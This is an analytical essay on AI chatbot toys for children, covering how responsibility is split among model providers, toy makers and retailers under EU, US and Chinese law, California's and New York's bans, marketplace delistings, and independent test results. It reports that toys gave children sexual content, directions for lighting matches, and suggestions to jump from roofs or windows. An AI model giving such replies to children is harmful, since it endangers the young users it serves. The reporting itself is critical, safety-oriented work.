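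Hinduja's account of Kumma suggests that outside testing can help get toy makers to fix their products. After the bad publicity, FoloToy ran a safety audit, and the bear came back without the sexual conversations or the instructions for starting a fire. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma stopped inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice. But OpenAI had also cut FoloToy off, so publicity may not have been the only reason for the changes. Alilo also faced publicity in 2025, and its bunny failed again a year later.

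A second objection is that review would favor large firms. If a review costs a toy maker $20,000, a company that sells a million toys pays two cents per toy, while one that sells a thousand bears at $99 gives up a fifth of its revenue. Large companies are not necessarily more careful, though some critics might welcome this effect because they worry most about obscure sellers. OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest, since it would decide which of Mattel's competitors could use its models while Mattel was its partner. Lower fees for small companies and a standard written by an outside body would reduce these problems.

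The objection that strict providers would lose customers to lax ones is harder to answer. A toy maker like FoloToy can switch models by changing a few settings. If OpenAI introduced a two-month review on its own, some toy makers would switch, perhaps to a model with weaker safeguards. A law that applied to every provider would remove much of the incentive to switch, but it would do little about models that toy makers have already downloaded.

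This objection means that one provider's strictness may not make children safer, but the existence of a worse supplier does not excuse a provider that sells access carelessly. The objection is weaker against a register than against a full review, since few honest toy makers would change suppliers to avoid answering one question.

PIRG's letter to six toy makers shows that it does not claim providers alone should be held responsible. OpenAI calls responsible use "a shared priority" in its usage policies, but the penalties it describes there apply to the people who use its services.

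## The case for dividing responsibility by law along the supply chain

Supporters of divided responsibility want the law to hold each company responsible for the part it controls and require it to help the next company in the chain comply. The model provider would have to explain how its model tends to fail, and the toy maker would have to use that information when testing the finished toy.

Madeline Pendley (2026), a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, proposed a version of this division on November 27 in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*. The toy maker would have the main responsibility for arranging and paying for safety tests, and the company that supplies the AI would cooperate. If the toy maker switched AI providers, gave the toy new conversational abilities or changed its filter, the toy would need another evaluation before the change reached children.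 Independent testers would evaluate the significant changes.

Pendley argues that a change to a toy's software should be treated like a change to its materials. Few people would object to a new safety check if a manufacturer changed the material of a stuffed animal. Such checks matter even when a toy has tested well. The Kumma bear did better in PIRG's 2026 tests, but Pendley notes that it had become less clear which model the bear was using, so a parent who reads that result can't know whether it will still apply later.

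The proposal also makes online marketplaces responsible for contacting families who already own a dangerous toy. Amazon and eBay can do this because they have purchase records, while a toy maker that sells through them may be unable to.

Pendley does not define cooperation, which could mean sending a toy maker a two-page summary or giving the toy maker's engineers access for a month of testing. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so a toy maker may not know that it needs to retest. Three European laws address these questions in more detail, but most of the rules relevant to toys do not apply yet.

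### The AI Act: paperwork now, heavier duties in 2028

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places some duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the model ends up in a toy. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, these companies must give documentation to anyone who intends to build on their model, and the documentation must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of that model.

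The provider puts its own test results in a separate file that regulators can ask to see. The minimum list of information for customers, reproduced on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page, includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the types of input it takes, but not test results. A toy maker could therefore receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model talks about sex to a user who sounds five years old.

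These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The later deadline applies to GPT-4o, the model in the original Kumma, because OpenAI released it in May 2024. A toy maker that does not get its documentation from the model provider can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it must give its name, and a small company may hesitate to report a supplier that its product depends on. Families cannot use this channel because it is only for companies that build on a model.

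The toy maker has a separate duty to ensure that an AI system that talks with people lets them know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that lawmakers did not postpone the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2, 2026.

The Act's demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system inside a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product (or the product itself) and if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale.

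Toys seem to meet the second condition almost automatically. Toy makers can often certify their own products if they follow official standards, but under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), choosing this route does not take a toy out of the high-risk class. The dispute will therefore be about whether the AI in a talking bear is a safety component.

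Lawmakers clarified the term "safety component" in July 2026, in amendments that the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A filter that stops a toy bear from explaining how to light matches fits the first description quite well. The bear's language model could qualify only under the second, and it may not qualify at all.

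The Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May, support both sides. They count incorrect outputs as failures and include serious psychological trauma as harm to health. They also require the danger to be more than theoretical, which PIRG's tests would help to show. But a provider could argue that a model has not malfunctioned if it correctly explains how to strike a match. The only toy among the Commission's examples recommends music and is not high-risk. A bear that will talk about anything is clearly more dangerous, but the Commission has not said how much more dangerous a toy must be to count as high-risk.

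The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out each company's duties if the bear is high-risk. A toy maker that sells the system under its own name becomes the legal "provider" of the high-risk system, even if another company trained the model. It must then manage risks, keep technical records and get the system assessed. The company that supplies the model must sign a written agreement with the toy maker specifying the information, technical access and other help it will give. The July amendments explicitly added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement. This requirement is the closest European law comes to Pendley's duty to cooperate, and it is firmer because the toy maker has a contract to rely on.

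None of this applies to toys yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments moved the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, a year later than the original Act had set. Systems on the market before then need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a toy's AI model would probably count as a significant change, though a toy maker could dispute that.

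### The Toy Safety Regulation: everything on the toy maker's side

The European Union's Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), will replace a 2009 directive. It came into force on January 1, 2026, but according to PTAC, Latvia's consumer protection authority, it will apply to toys only from August 1, 2030.

The regulation requires that a toy not endanger children's health or safety when they use it in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children." The requirement applies for as long as people can be expected to use the toy, which suits a connected bear because it can become unsafe long after the sale. The manufacturer must assess the hazards before selling the toy and update the assessment when new information appears. The preamble adds that the assessment of a connected toy should cover risks to mental health where appropriate.

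The regulation also contains a version of Pendley's retesting rule. An outside body that has certified a toy must review the certificate when necessary, in particular when the manufacturer changes the toy's components. The lawmakers were probably thinking of materials such as plastic and paint, and the regulation does not settle whether a language model on a remote server is a component of the toy. If it is, a toy maker that switches models would need a review.

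An importer must check that the manufacturer has carried out the assessment, and both importers and shops must stop selling a toy they have reason to believe breaks the rules. The regulation's list of responsible businesses includes manufacturers, importers, distributors, and the warehouses that store and ship goods for others. It does not include component suppliers, so a model provider has no direct duties under it.

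### The Product Liability Directive: damages from any of them

While the first two laws aim to prevent harm, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), covers who pays after it happens. Liability is strict, meaning that an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the new rules extend this regime to software and require companies to disclose evidence in court, which matters to a family with no record of what a toy said.

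Under the directive, software counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud. A company that makes a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the component makes the finished product defective. If several companies are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. The directive also covers damage to psychological health, but only if it is medically recognized, so a child who is upset for an evening after a sexual conversation would have no claim.

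A model provider would have two good defenses. The directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and the provider could argue that directions for striking a match are information. The family would reply that the defective product is the software that gave those directions to a small child. The provider could also rely on an exemption for component makers, which applies when the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The toy maker chose to put a model meant for adults in a toy bear and wrote instructions for it in a system prompt. This second defense would be weaker if the provider had approved the model for use in toys for young children.

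The directive also addresses a difficulty Pendley raises. Lawyers in product cases usually try to reconstruct the state of a product when it left the manufacturer's control, but a toy maker can keep changing a connected toy for years. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from software or updates under its control after the sale.

EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to write these rules into national law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the starting point one day earlier, so the directive covers products that reach the market after December 8. Almost every AI toy that European children receive this Christmas will therefore fall under the old 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

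### One bear under three laws

In a hypothetical case, a company in Shenzhen sells a toy bear in Ireland in 2031, when all three laws apply in full. An Irish importer brings it in, and an American provider supplies the model through its API. The bear tells a six-year-old how to strike a match, and the child is badly burned.

| Law | What the model provider owes | Who has the main duty | Applies from |
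|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for the toy maker | Model provider | August 2, 2025; older models by August 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A written agreement, technical access and other help | Toy maker | August 2, 2028 |
| Toy Safety Regulation | Nothing directly | Toy maker, then importer and shop | August 1, 2030 |
| Product Liability Directive | Damages, if the model was defective and made the bear defective | Toy maker and importer, plus any liable component maker | Products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 |

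Before the sale, the provider must give the toy maker its standard documentation. If the AI in the bear is a safety component, the provider must also supply whatever the written agreement specifies, perhaps a test account and a warning before each model update. Otherwise, the toy maker can demand only the standard documentation under the AI Act. Under the toy law, the authorities would ask the Shenzhen company for its safety assessment and could order corrective measures, but they could not ask the provider for anything.

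Suppose a court sets the damages at €1.8 million and the toy maker has only €300,000. If the model was defective, the family can collect the whole €1.8 million from the provider. The provider can then recover at most €300,000 from the toy maker, so it loses at least €1.5 million. If the model was not defective, the provider pays nothing. The family can still claim the full amount from the importer, because the directive makes importers liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. According to the European Parliament's summary, an online platform can also be liable in some cases.

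As in the earlier example under OpenAI's terms, an indemnity would only move the cost between the companies. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that businesses cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people.

### The United States: children's data and stalled bills

American federal law has no equivalent to this system. The closest law is COPPA, which divides responsibility for children's data but not for what a toy says. A company could get proper consent from parents and protect every recording, and its toy could still discuss sex with a four-year-old without violating COPPA.

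COPPA's duties fall on an "operator," a company that runs an online service for children and collects personal information through it or has another company do so on its behalf. A toy maker is clearly an operator if its toy records children. A supplier is also an operator if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information directly from users of a children's service.

Model providers usually receive a child's words from the toy maker's server rather than from the child, so they can argue that they are only service providers. The toy maker must then get their written assurance that they will protect the data. If a toy sends recordings straight to a provider, the provider's duties under COPPA can depend on whether it knows the toy is for children. The register of children's products that PIRG's R.J. Cross wants would give providers that knowledge, so a cautious lawyer might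 advise them not to ask which products are for children.

A September 2025 FTC case involved a toy maker that let a supplier collect children's data. Apitor, a Chinese company, sold programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14 and an Android app to control them. The app contained JPush, a software kit from another Chinese company. According to the complaint, the kit collected children's precise locations, which its developer could use for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor had not told parents or asked for their consent, though it claimed to comply with COPPA.

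The government brought its case against Apitor, not the developer of the kit, and Apitor could not escape responsibility because someone else had written the code. The same reasoning should apply to a toy maker whose speech or language supplier misuses children's data. But the settlement also shows that holding a small company responsible has limits, since the government suspended the $500,000 penalty because Apitor could not pay.

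The Bondu case, by contrast, began with the toy maker's own system. In January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's web portal and read children's conversations with its stuffed dinosaur. The portal exposed about 50,000 chat records, along with details such as children's names and birth dates. Bondu closed it within minutes of the researchers' report and said it had found no sign that anyone else had looked at the records. No model provider could have prevented this, since the fault lay in a login page. The case illustrates why the toy maker alone has to answer for some failures, however strict the rules for providers become.

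Congress has considered dividing liability for injuries as well. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer, such as a toy maker, would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would be expensive to settle whether a system prompt that makes a chatbot built for adults talk as a teddy bear counts as a substantial modification.

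The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, which could affect the indemnities in providers' standard terms. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, so a family could at least start a case against a Chinese model company.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. The bill would not protect the maker of a model in a toy, because a child is not a professional. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

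States have moved faster. By June 1, 2026, at least ten had enacted laws that year on companion chatbots or similar technology, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), and California's Senate had passed a four-year moratorium on toys that contain such chatbots. A company that sells the same toy nationwide may therefore face a different division of duties in each state.

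### China: duties on whoever offers the service

China puts duties on both the model company and the toy maker, and depends less on agreements between them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI count a company that offers its model to others through an API as a service provider, so a model company cannot say that only the toy maker serves the public. Newer rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, cover products that simulate a personality and interact emotionally with people. A talking toy marketed as a friend fits that description well. Companies that offer such products must have a special mode for minors and get a guardian's consent before providing emotional companionship to young children. BubblePal's maker would have to meet these rules for the pendants it sells in China, but not for the ones it sells in America.

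### When each company relies on the other

The main risk of dividing responsibility is that each company will count on the other to catch a problem. Suppose that a provider's safeguards stop 95% of unsuitable replies and a toy maker's filter stops 95% of whatever gets through. Out of 10,000 conversations in which the model would otherwise say something unsuitable, about 25 go wrong. If the toy maker decides that the provider's safeguards are good enough and drops its filter, the number rises to 500. The provider's safeguards have not become any worse. (In practice the two layers would often fail on the same replies, so the benefit of having both is smaller than this calculation suggests.)

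The structure of European law creates a similar problem. The Toy Safety Regulation leaves the particular hazards of AI to the AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that the AI Act does not change a product's risk profile but builds on the classification in the product's own law. Neither law has a specific rule about what a toy bear may say to a child. Toy makers have only the general requirement that toys be safe, and no official standard translates this into a test for conversations.

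A provider can also avoid part of its duty to help. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share documentation, known failures and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. Google's ban on using the Gemini API in services for children might have this effect if Google wrote it with high-risk uses in mind. That would be reasonable if the ban kept Gemini out of toys, but if toy makers ignored it, Google would owe them less help than it would without the ban.

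The separate requirement for a written agreement has no such exception, which makes it more useful. If a provider refuses to sign, the toy maker cannot comply and should not sell the toy. But a toy maker that downloads an open-weight model may never deal with its developer. The exception for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models, so the Act seems to require an agreement that the two companies have no practical reason to make.

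Lawmakers can close some of these gaps by giving companies overlapping duties instead of separate ones. The Product Liability Directive does this for damages. A provider that might have to pay the family's whole claim has a reason to find out whether a toy maker uses a filter, and a toy maker in the same position has a reason to ask about the model's failures. But this works only if courts will find a general-purpose model defective. If they always blame the toy's design, the provider can keep relying on the toy maker.

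The best way to prevent harm is probably to bar one named company from selling the toy until all the safeguards are in place. Both Pendley and the AI Act place this duty on the toy maker. That gives the toy maker a strong reason to demand information from the model provider, as long as someone checks. Toy makers that can certify their own products may never have to show an outsider what information they received, and a seller that ships toys individually from abroad may not have assessed them at all.

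## The case for keeping AI toys off the market until they are tested

Liability rules mostly determine who pays after a child is hurt, and Europe's pre-sale rules let many toy makers certify their own products. Fairplay, the California policy group Children Now and California state senator Steve Padilla want lawmakers and retailers to block sales of AI toys.

Supporters of testing AI toys before sale argue that a four-year-old cannot read a warning or judge whether an answer is dangerous, and that compensation cannot undo an injury such as a burn. "It's ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here," Rachel Franz of Fairplay told NPR, as quoted in MPR News' *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Fairplay began its campaign that November with its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), a warning to parents that more than 150 experts and groups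 endorsed.

A year later the toys were still spreading, and the campaigners turned to the companies that sell them. Franz calls Amazon and eBay the two largest distributors of AI chatbot toys. Thousands of companies make such toys, so it is easier to persuade two marketplaces than every maker. A sales ban also works whatever model is inside the toy, so Amazon can stop selling a bear that runs on a downloaded copy of Llama even though OpenAI cannot cut it off.

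### California's SB 867

Padilla's bill, SB 867, became law on September 10, 2026, as Chapter 189 of that year's statutes. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as any physical item that a company designs, makes or markets as a plaything for children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over many conversations.

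The definition leaves out customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. It clearly covers a bear sold as a child's best friend. A plastic dinosaur that answers questions about fossils and forgets each conversation might fall outside it, though a court would have to decide.

From January 1, 2027, nobody may manufacture, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possess one with intent to sell it, or offer one to a retailer. The ban expires on January 1, 2031. Families may keep and use the toys they own.

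A court would probably reject a toy maker's argument that its bear does not "include" a chatbot since the model runs on a distant server. Under that reading, almost no AI toy would be covered.

The law does not seem to reach a model provider that only supplies an API, because the banned acts all concern the toy itself. Such a provider loses some customers in California but faces no penalty for having served them. The law would seem to reach a provider that helps design a toy and sells it in its own shops, as Huawei does with Smart Hanhan in China.

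Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. Padilla placed the ban in a chapter of state law that already regulated companion chatbots. According to *SB 867* (2026), a June analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can ask a court to stop it and to award legal fees plus actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

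This is an odd way to enforce a law meant to prevent harm. If courts require harm to a child, nobody can sue under this provision in time to protect that child. A parent could argue that paying $99 for an illegal toy bear is enough of an injury to sue. If courts accept that, 1,000 buyers could together claim at least $1 million, a risk that would matter more to Walmart than to a small vendor in Shenzhen.

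### From 12 to 18 to 16

The age limit in California's SB 867 changed twice. The first draft, prepared on December 31 (California State Senate, 2025), covered toys for children aged 12 or under. By late March 2026 the limit was under 18, where it remained at the June hearing. Legislators lowered it to under 16 before the final votes (version history in CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate without opposition. The announcement from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, still gives the limit as 18 in one paragraph and 16 in others.

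A less conspicuous amendment, which takes into account how a product is marketed, may matter more. Earlier versions covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children, so a company could have pointed to its stated intentions. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026) reports that campaigners found many Amazon listings with "for kids 3+" in the title and an age setting of 16 to 18. A seller could have used that setting to argue that the toy was for older teenagers. Under the final wording, the listing's title should be enough to bring the toy within the ban.

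### New York and other states

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on selling AI-enabled children's toys on November 24. Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that the ban applies to online and physical shops but came too late for the holiday season. The two laws differ most in who can enforce them.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
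| Toys covered | For children under 16 | For children 12 and under |
| In force | January 1, 2027, to January 1, 2031 | February 22, 2027, for five years |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Proof of injury | Required | Not required |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day per violation |
| Supplying a model by API | Not among the banned acts | Not among the banned acts |

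New York's attorney general can act before any child is hurt, which fits the purpose of a ban better. But while the bill's ban applies to anyone who makes, distributes or sells a chatbot toy, the attorney general may sue only an "operator," meaning a company that "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy" (New York State Senate, 2026).

A toy maker counts as an operator and commits a banned act. A model provider might count as an operator, but renting out a model is not a banned act. A shop commits a banned act when it sells the toy, but it would argue that it does not operate or provide the AI. The attorney general could reply that the shop provides the AI companion by selling the toy. The bill's first version, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in March, avoided this problem by allowing a case against anyone who broke the law.

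Few other states have gone this far. Members of Pennsylvania's House have proposed a three-year moratorium. A Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died, and a member of Congress has introduced a federal bill, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026). About a sixth of Americans live in California and New York, so toy makers can still legally sell AI toys to most of the country.

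### Retailers act before the laws do

Retailers removed AI toys weeks before either ban was due to start. In mid-November, NBC News contacted retailers selling Contixo's AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that had described atrocities to its testers. Tangermann (2026) reported on November 17, in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, that Walmart, Target and Macy's had promised to pull the cat from their online stores, while Amazon had not responded and was still selling it. By November 20, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the products that PIRG flagged in its own tests, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

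When a marketplace removes AI toys one listing at a time, another seller can list the same toy again. The British group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny that was connected to ChatGPT and listed for ages three and up. Amazon took down the listing, but a different seller listed the bunny again 48 hours later, and Amazon had to remove it a second time. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) relays this account from the Guardian.

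On November 23, more than 155 groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay, arguing that "These products should be shown to be safe before they reach children." They asked both companies to suspend every AI chatbot toy likely to be used by children under 16 until it had passed independent safety tests, including for children's privacy and psychological development. They also asked the companies to end listings that present chatbots to children as friends, and to provide warnings and refunds to families who had already bought a toy.

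Amazon acted within days, and by December 2 it was well on the way to removing most AI toys for children, according to a Fairplay statement quoted in Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026). Giella reported that the toys Amazon removed included those from Miko, Curio, Ropet, Alilo and Contixo, while AI companions for adults stayed on sale. Amazon also said it would not sell these toys in California once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

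eBay followed on December 4 with a worldwide ban on toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot," in a spokesperson's words quoted by Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. The wording resembles California's, but "connect to" is clearer than "includes" for a toy whose model runs elsewhere. Amazon's removals covered only the United States and Canada, as Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, pointed out in Fairplay's response to eBay's decision. A British parent could therefore still find on Amazon a toy that an American parent could not.

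### What Amazon's approval rule requires

Amazon has disclosed very little about its new approval rule for brands that sell AI toys. Its statement to PIRG does not list the safety and privacy requirements, name anyone who tests the toys, or mention whether a brand must tell Amazon which model a toy uses. Amazon gave the same statement to NBC News, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026).

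Without that information, Amazon could approve a toy running on one model and keep selling it after the maker switched to another. The statement also refers to approving brands rather than individual toys, so a company with one carefully made toy might be able to add a carelessly made one unless Amazon checks each toy separately.

Amazon already checked toys, but since September 2025 it has phased in a requirement that an approved testing company verify the compliance of sellers' children's toys every year, according to STC's *Amazon Children's Toys A Comprehensive Guide to "Direct Validation"*. On Amazon's North American sites, the test report must be less than a year old. An Amazon employee confirmed on the company's seller forum that all children's toys would need annual testing. But conventional toy tests look for hazards such as small parts, lead and flammable fabric, so an AI teddy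 bear can pass all of them and still explain how to strike a match.

Walmart told Giella that it has controls to block AI-powered toys that do not meet its certification requirements, but it was selling the Contixo cat until NBC News contacted it. Either the controls came later or the cat got past them, and neither suggests that a retailer's private approval process can replace published tests.

### The argument that a ban also stops safer toys

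The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects that California's Senate Bill 867 would treat a toy with good filters and parental controls exactly like a toy with none. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that companies lose any incentive to compete on safety when "no level of safety makes their product legal to sell." California's other toy rules identify a hazard, set a standard and hold manufacturers to it, and the foundation wants the same approach for chatbot toys.

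Miko's robot is a good example for this side. The company told Giella that PIRG's 2026 report had credited the robot with the most consistent guardrails. PIRG's researchers also found that it protested less when they ended a conversation, and that owners could switch the chatbot off entirely. Amazon removed the robot anyway, along with the Contixo cat.

Even the best toy on the market may not be good enough. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a statement from the law's sponsor, describes a tester who told the Miko robot about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window.

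Toy makers also probably gained little from making toys safe even without a ban. Parents can't hear a toy's worst answers in a shop, so a careful maker has trouble charging more than a careless one. Alilo's bunny failed PIRG's tests two years in a row while it was legal everywhere in the United States. Requiring toys to pass a published safety test would give makers a stronger incentive than either the open market or a ban that offers no way for a toy to qualify for sale.

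The foundation also complains that SB 867 will restrict California developers while foreign companies keep working, and the law's wording supports this. It bans manufacturing as well as selling, with no exception for research or export. Read literally, it would stop a company in Oakland from building a single prototype for a supervised study, while a competitor in Shenzhen could build thousands of toys and sell them in Texas.

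Retailers had a narrower objection. The California Retailers Association asked legislators to make shops liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. The final text contains no such condition, so a shop could be liable for a doll whose box never mentioned a chatbot. That is harsh on an honest shop, but it also gives every shop a reason to ask suppliers what is inside the toy. Under the retailers' version, a shop would be safer if it never asked. (The same problem arises with model providers and American privacy law.)

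The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, complained in June that its definition of a toy was vague and would invite lawsuits. Legislators later limited the definition to physical products, which should exclude tutoring apps but not a talking globe sold for play.

The toy industry prefers to rely on existing rules. The Toy Association's statement on connected toys cites its members' compliance with COPPA and an industry standard with guidance for makers of connected products. But COPPA does not govern what a toy says. Miko told Giella that it supports clear standards for technology in children's products and is working to comply with state laws.

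### The sponsors' answer, and what the laws leave out

Children Now, which sponsored SB 867, denies that the law chills innovation. It argued in its letter to the Assembly committee that a temporary ban gives policymakers and experts time to write safety standards for AI that talks directly to children. Padilla describes the law as a "pause button." The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics added that the bill does not affect educational technology or ordinary interactive toys, and that children "should not be the testing ground" for unregulated AI companions.

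A temporary ban is a good answer only if someone uses the time to study the toys or write standards for them. California's SB 867 does not tell any agency to write a standard, fund research or report back before 2031. New York's bill originally required four state officials to study the toys' risks and benefits within four years, including whether children become dependent on them and whether parents use the controls. An amended version dropped the study, although the sponsor's statement in June still described it. Both states could order such work separately, but if they don't, legislators will face the same question with little new evidence when the bans expire.

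In their letter, the campaigners ask for something more flexible than either law: a toy could return to sale as soon as independent tests showed it to be safe. That would answer much of the Reason Foundation's objection, since a company that built a better toy could sell it. The two sides would still disagree about what the tests should measure. Testers can check in a few weeks whether a toy bear explains how to use matches, at least for the AI model it uses at the time. To find out whether the bear affects children's friendships, they would need years and would have to give some children the toy.

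Some campaigners may oppose AI toys however they are tested. When eBay announced its ban, Franz said there was "no place for AI toys in children's lives."

### Marketplaces and the toys already sold

American law has no single rule on whether a marketplace is responsible for goods that other companies sell through it. Courts have looked at how closely the marketplace handled the product. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court allowed a woman burned by an exploding laptop battery to sue Amazon under the strict liability rules that apply to sellers. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped the package. *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021) involved a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in that case because Amazon had never owned the product.

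The same bear could therefore expose Amazon to a claim in California but not in Texas. eBay, which usually doesn't store or ship what its users sell, would be harder to sue in either state. SB 867 does not define "sell," so courts might have had to decide whether listing another company's toy counts as selling it. Amazon's promise to stop selling the toys in California makes that dispute less likely.

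In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls of toys and household goods, decided that Amazon is a "distributor" of products it stores and ships for other sellers. The agency later ordered Amazon to notify buyers of certain dangerous products and offer refunds, and Amazon challenged the order in court. The same reasoning could apply to AI toys, but the agency would first have to find that a toy poses a substantial risk of physical injury or illness. A toy that gives directions for lighting a match might meet that standard, but one that talks about sex almost certainly would not.

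A delisted toy keeps working in the homes that already have it, with the same prompt, model and microphone. Without a recall, families depend on what the marketplaces choose to do. Neither Amazon nor eBay has said what will happen to toys they have already sold, according to *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* (Brinsa, 2026). The California and New York laws do not require warnings or refunds.

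Delisting could even make such a toy worse. A small company that can no longer sell new bears has less money to fix the ones it has already sold, and if it shuts down its server, those bears stop talking.

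## Whose work decides what a toy says: the test results

The dispute over responsibility for AI toys depends partly on why the toys give children bad answers. If toy makers wrote careless prompts and left out filters, the contracts that hold them responsible are roughly right. If the models themselves become unreliable with a young user or in a long conversation, even a careful toy maker may sell an unsafe toy. PIRG, Common Sense Media and NBC News have all tested AI toys since November 2025. None ran a controlled comparison of models and guardrails, but their results still allow some inferences.

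| Tester and date | Toys | How the testers talked to them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRG, November 2025 | Kumma, Curio's Grok rocket and Miko 3 (a fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay online) | Set questions at the start of a conversation, then in conversations of 10 minutes to an hour | Kumma became sexually explicit in long conversations; all three gave the location of at least one dangerous object |
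| PIRG, December 2025 | Several, including Alilo's bunny | About 20 minutes with the bunny | The bunny discussed "kink" |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 | Prepared questions and free play, on accounts for ages 6 to 13 | 27% of replies unsuitable for children |
| PIRG, November 2026 | Seven, including Kumma, Alilo's bunny and GoLabs' panda | Short and long conversations | The bunny and the panda gave explicit answers; Kumma cut such conversations off |
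| NBC News, November 2026 | Contixo's cat and others | Questions to the cat about historical atrocities | The cat described rape and executions |

### One provider, several toys

The best evidence that toy makers influence what a toy says is that toys linked to the same provider behaved differently. Kumma was running on OpenAI's GPT-4o when it discussed sex with PIRG's researchers. Curio also lists OpenAI in its fine print, yet its rocket stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Murray and colleagues found that the rocket would readily discuss the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a researcher asked whether a Norse warrior would have weapons, it steered the conversation back to make-believe.

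Alilo's bunny fell somewhere in between. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a news report on PIRG's December tests, Alilo advertised the toy as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in Kumma. The bunny explained what "kink" means and seemed to encourage exploring it, but unlike Kumma, it did not list different kinds.

The AI models in these three toys may have been less similar than they seem. Curio also lists Perplexity, which may have supplied some or all of the rocket's replies. GPT-4o mini is a different model from GPT-4o. PIRG had to rely on what the companies said about their own products.

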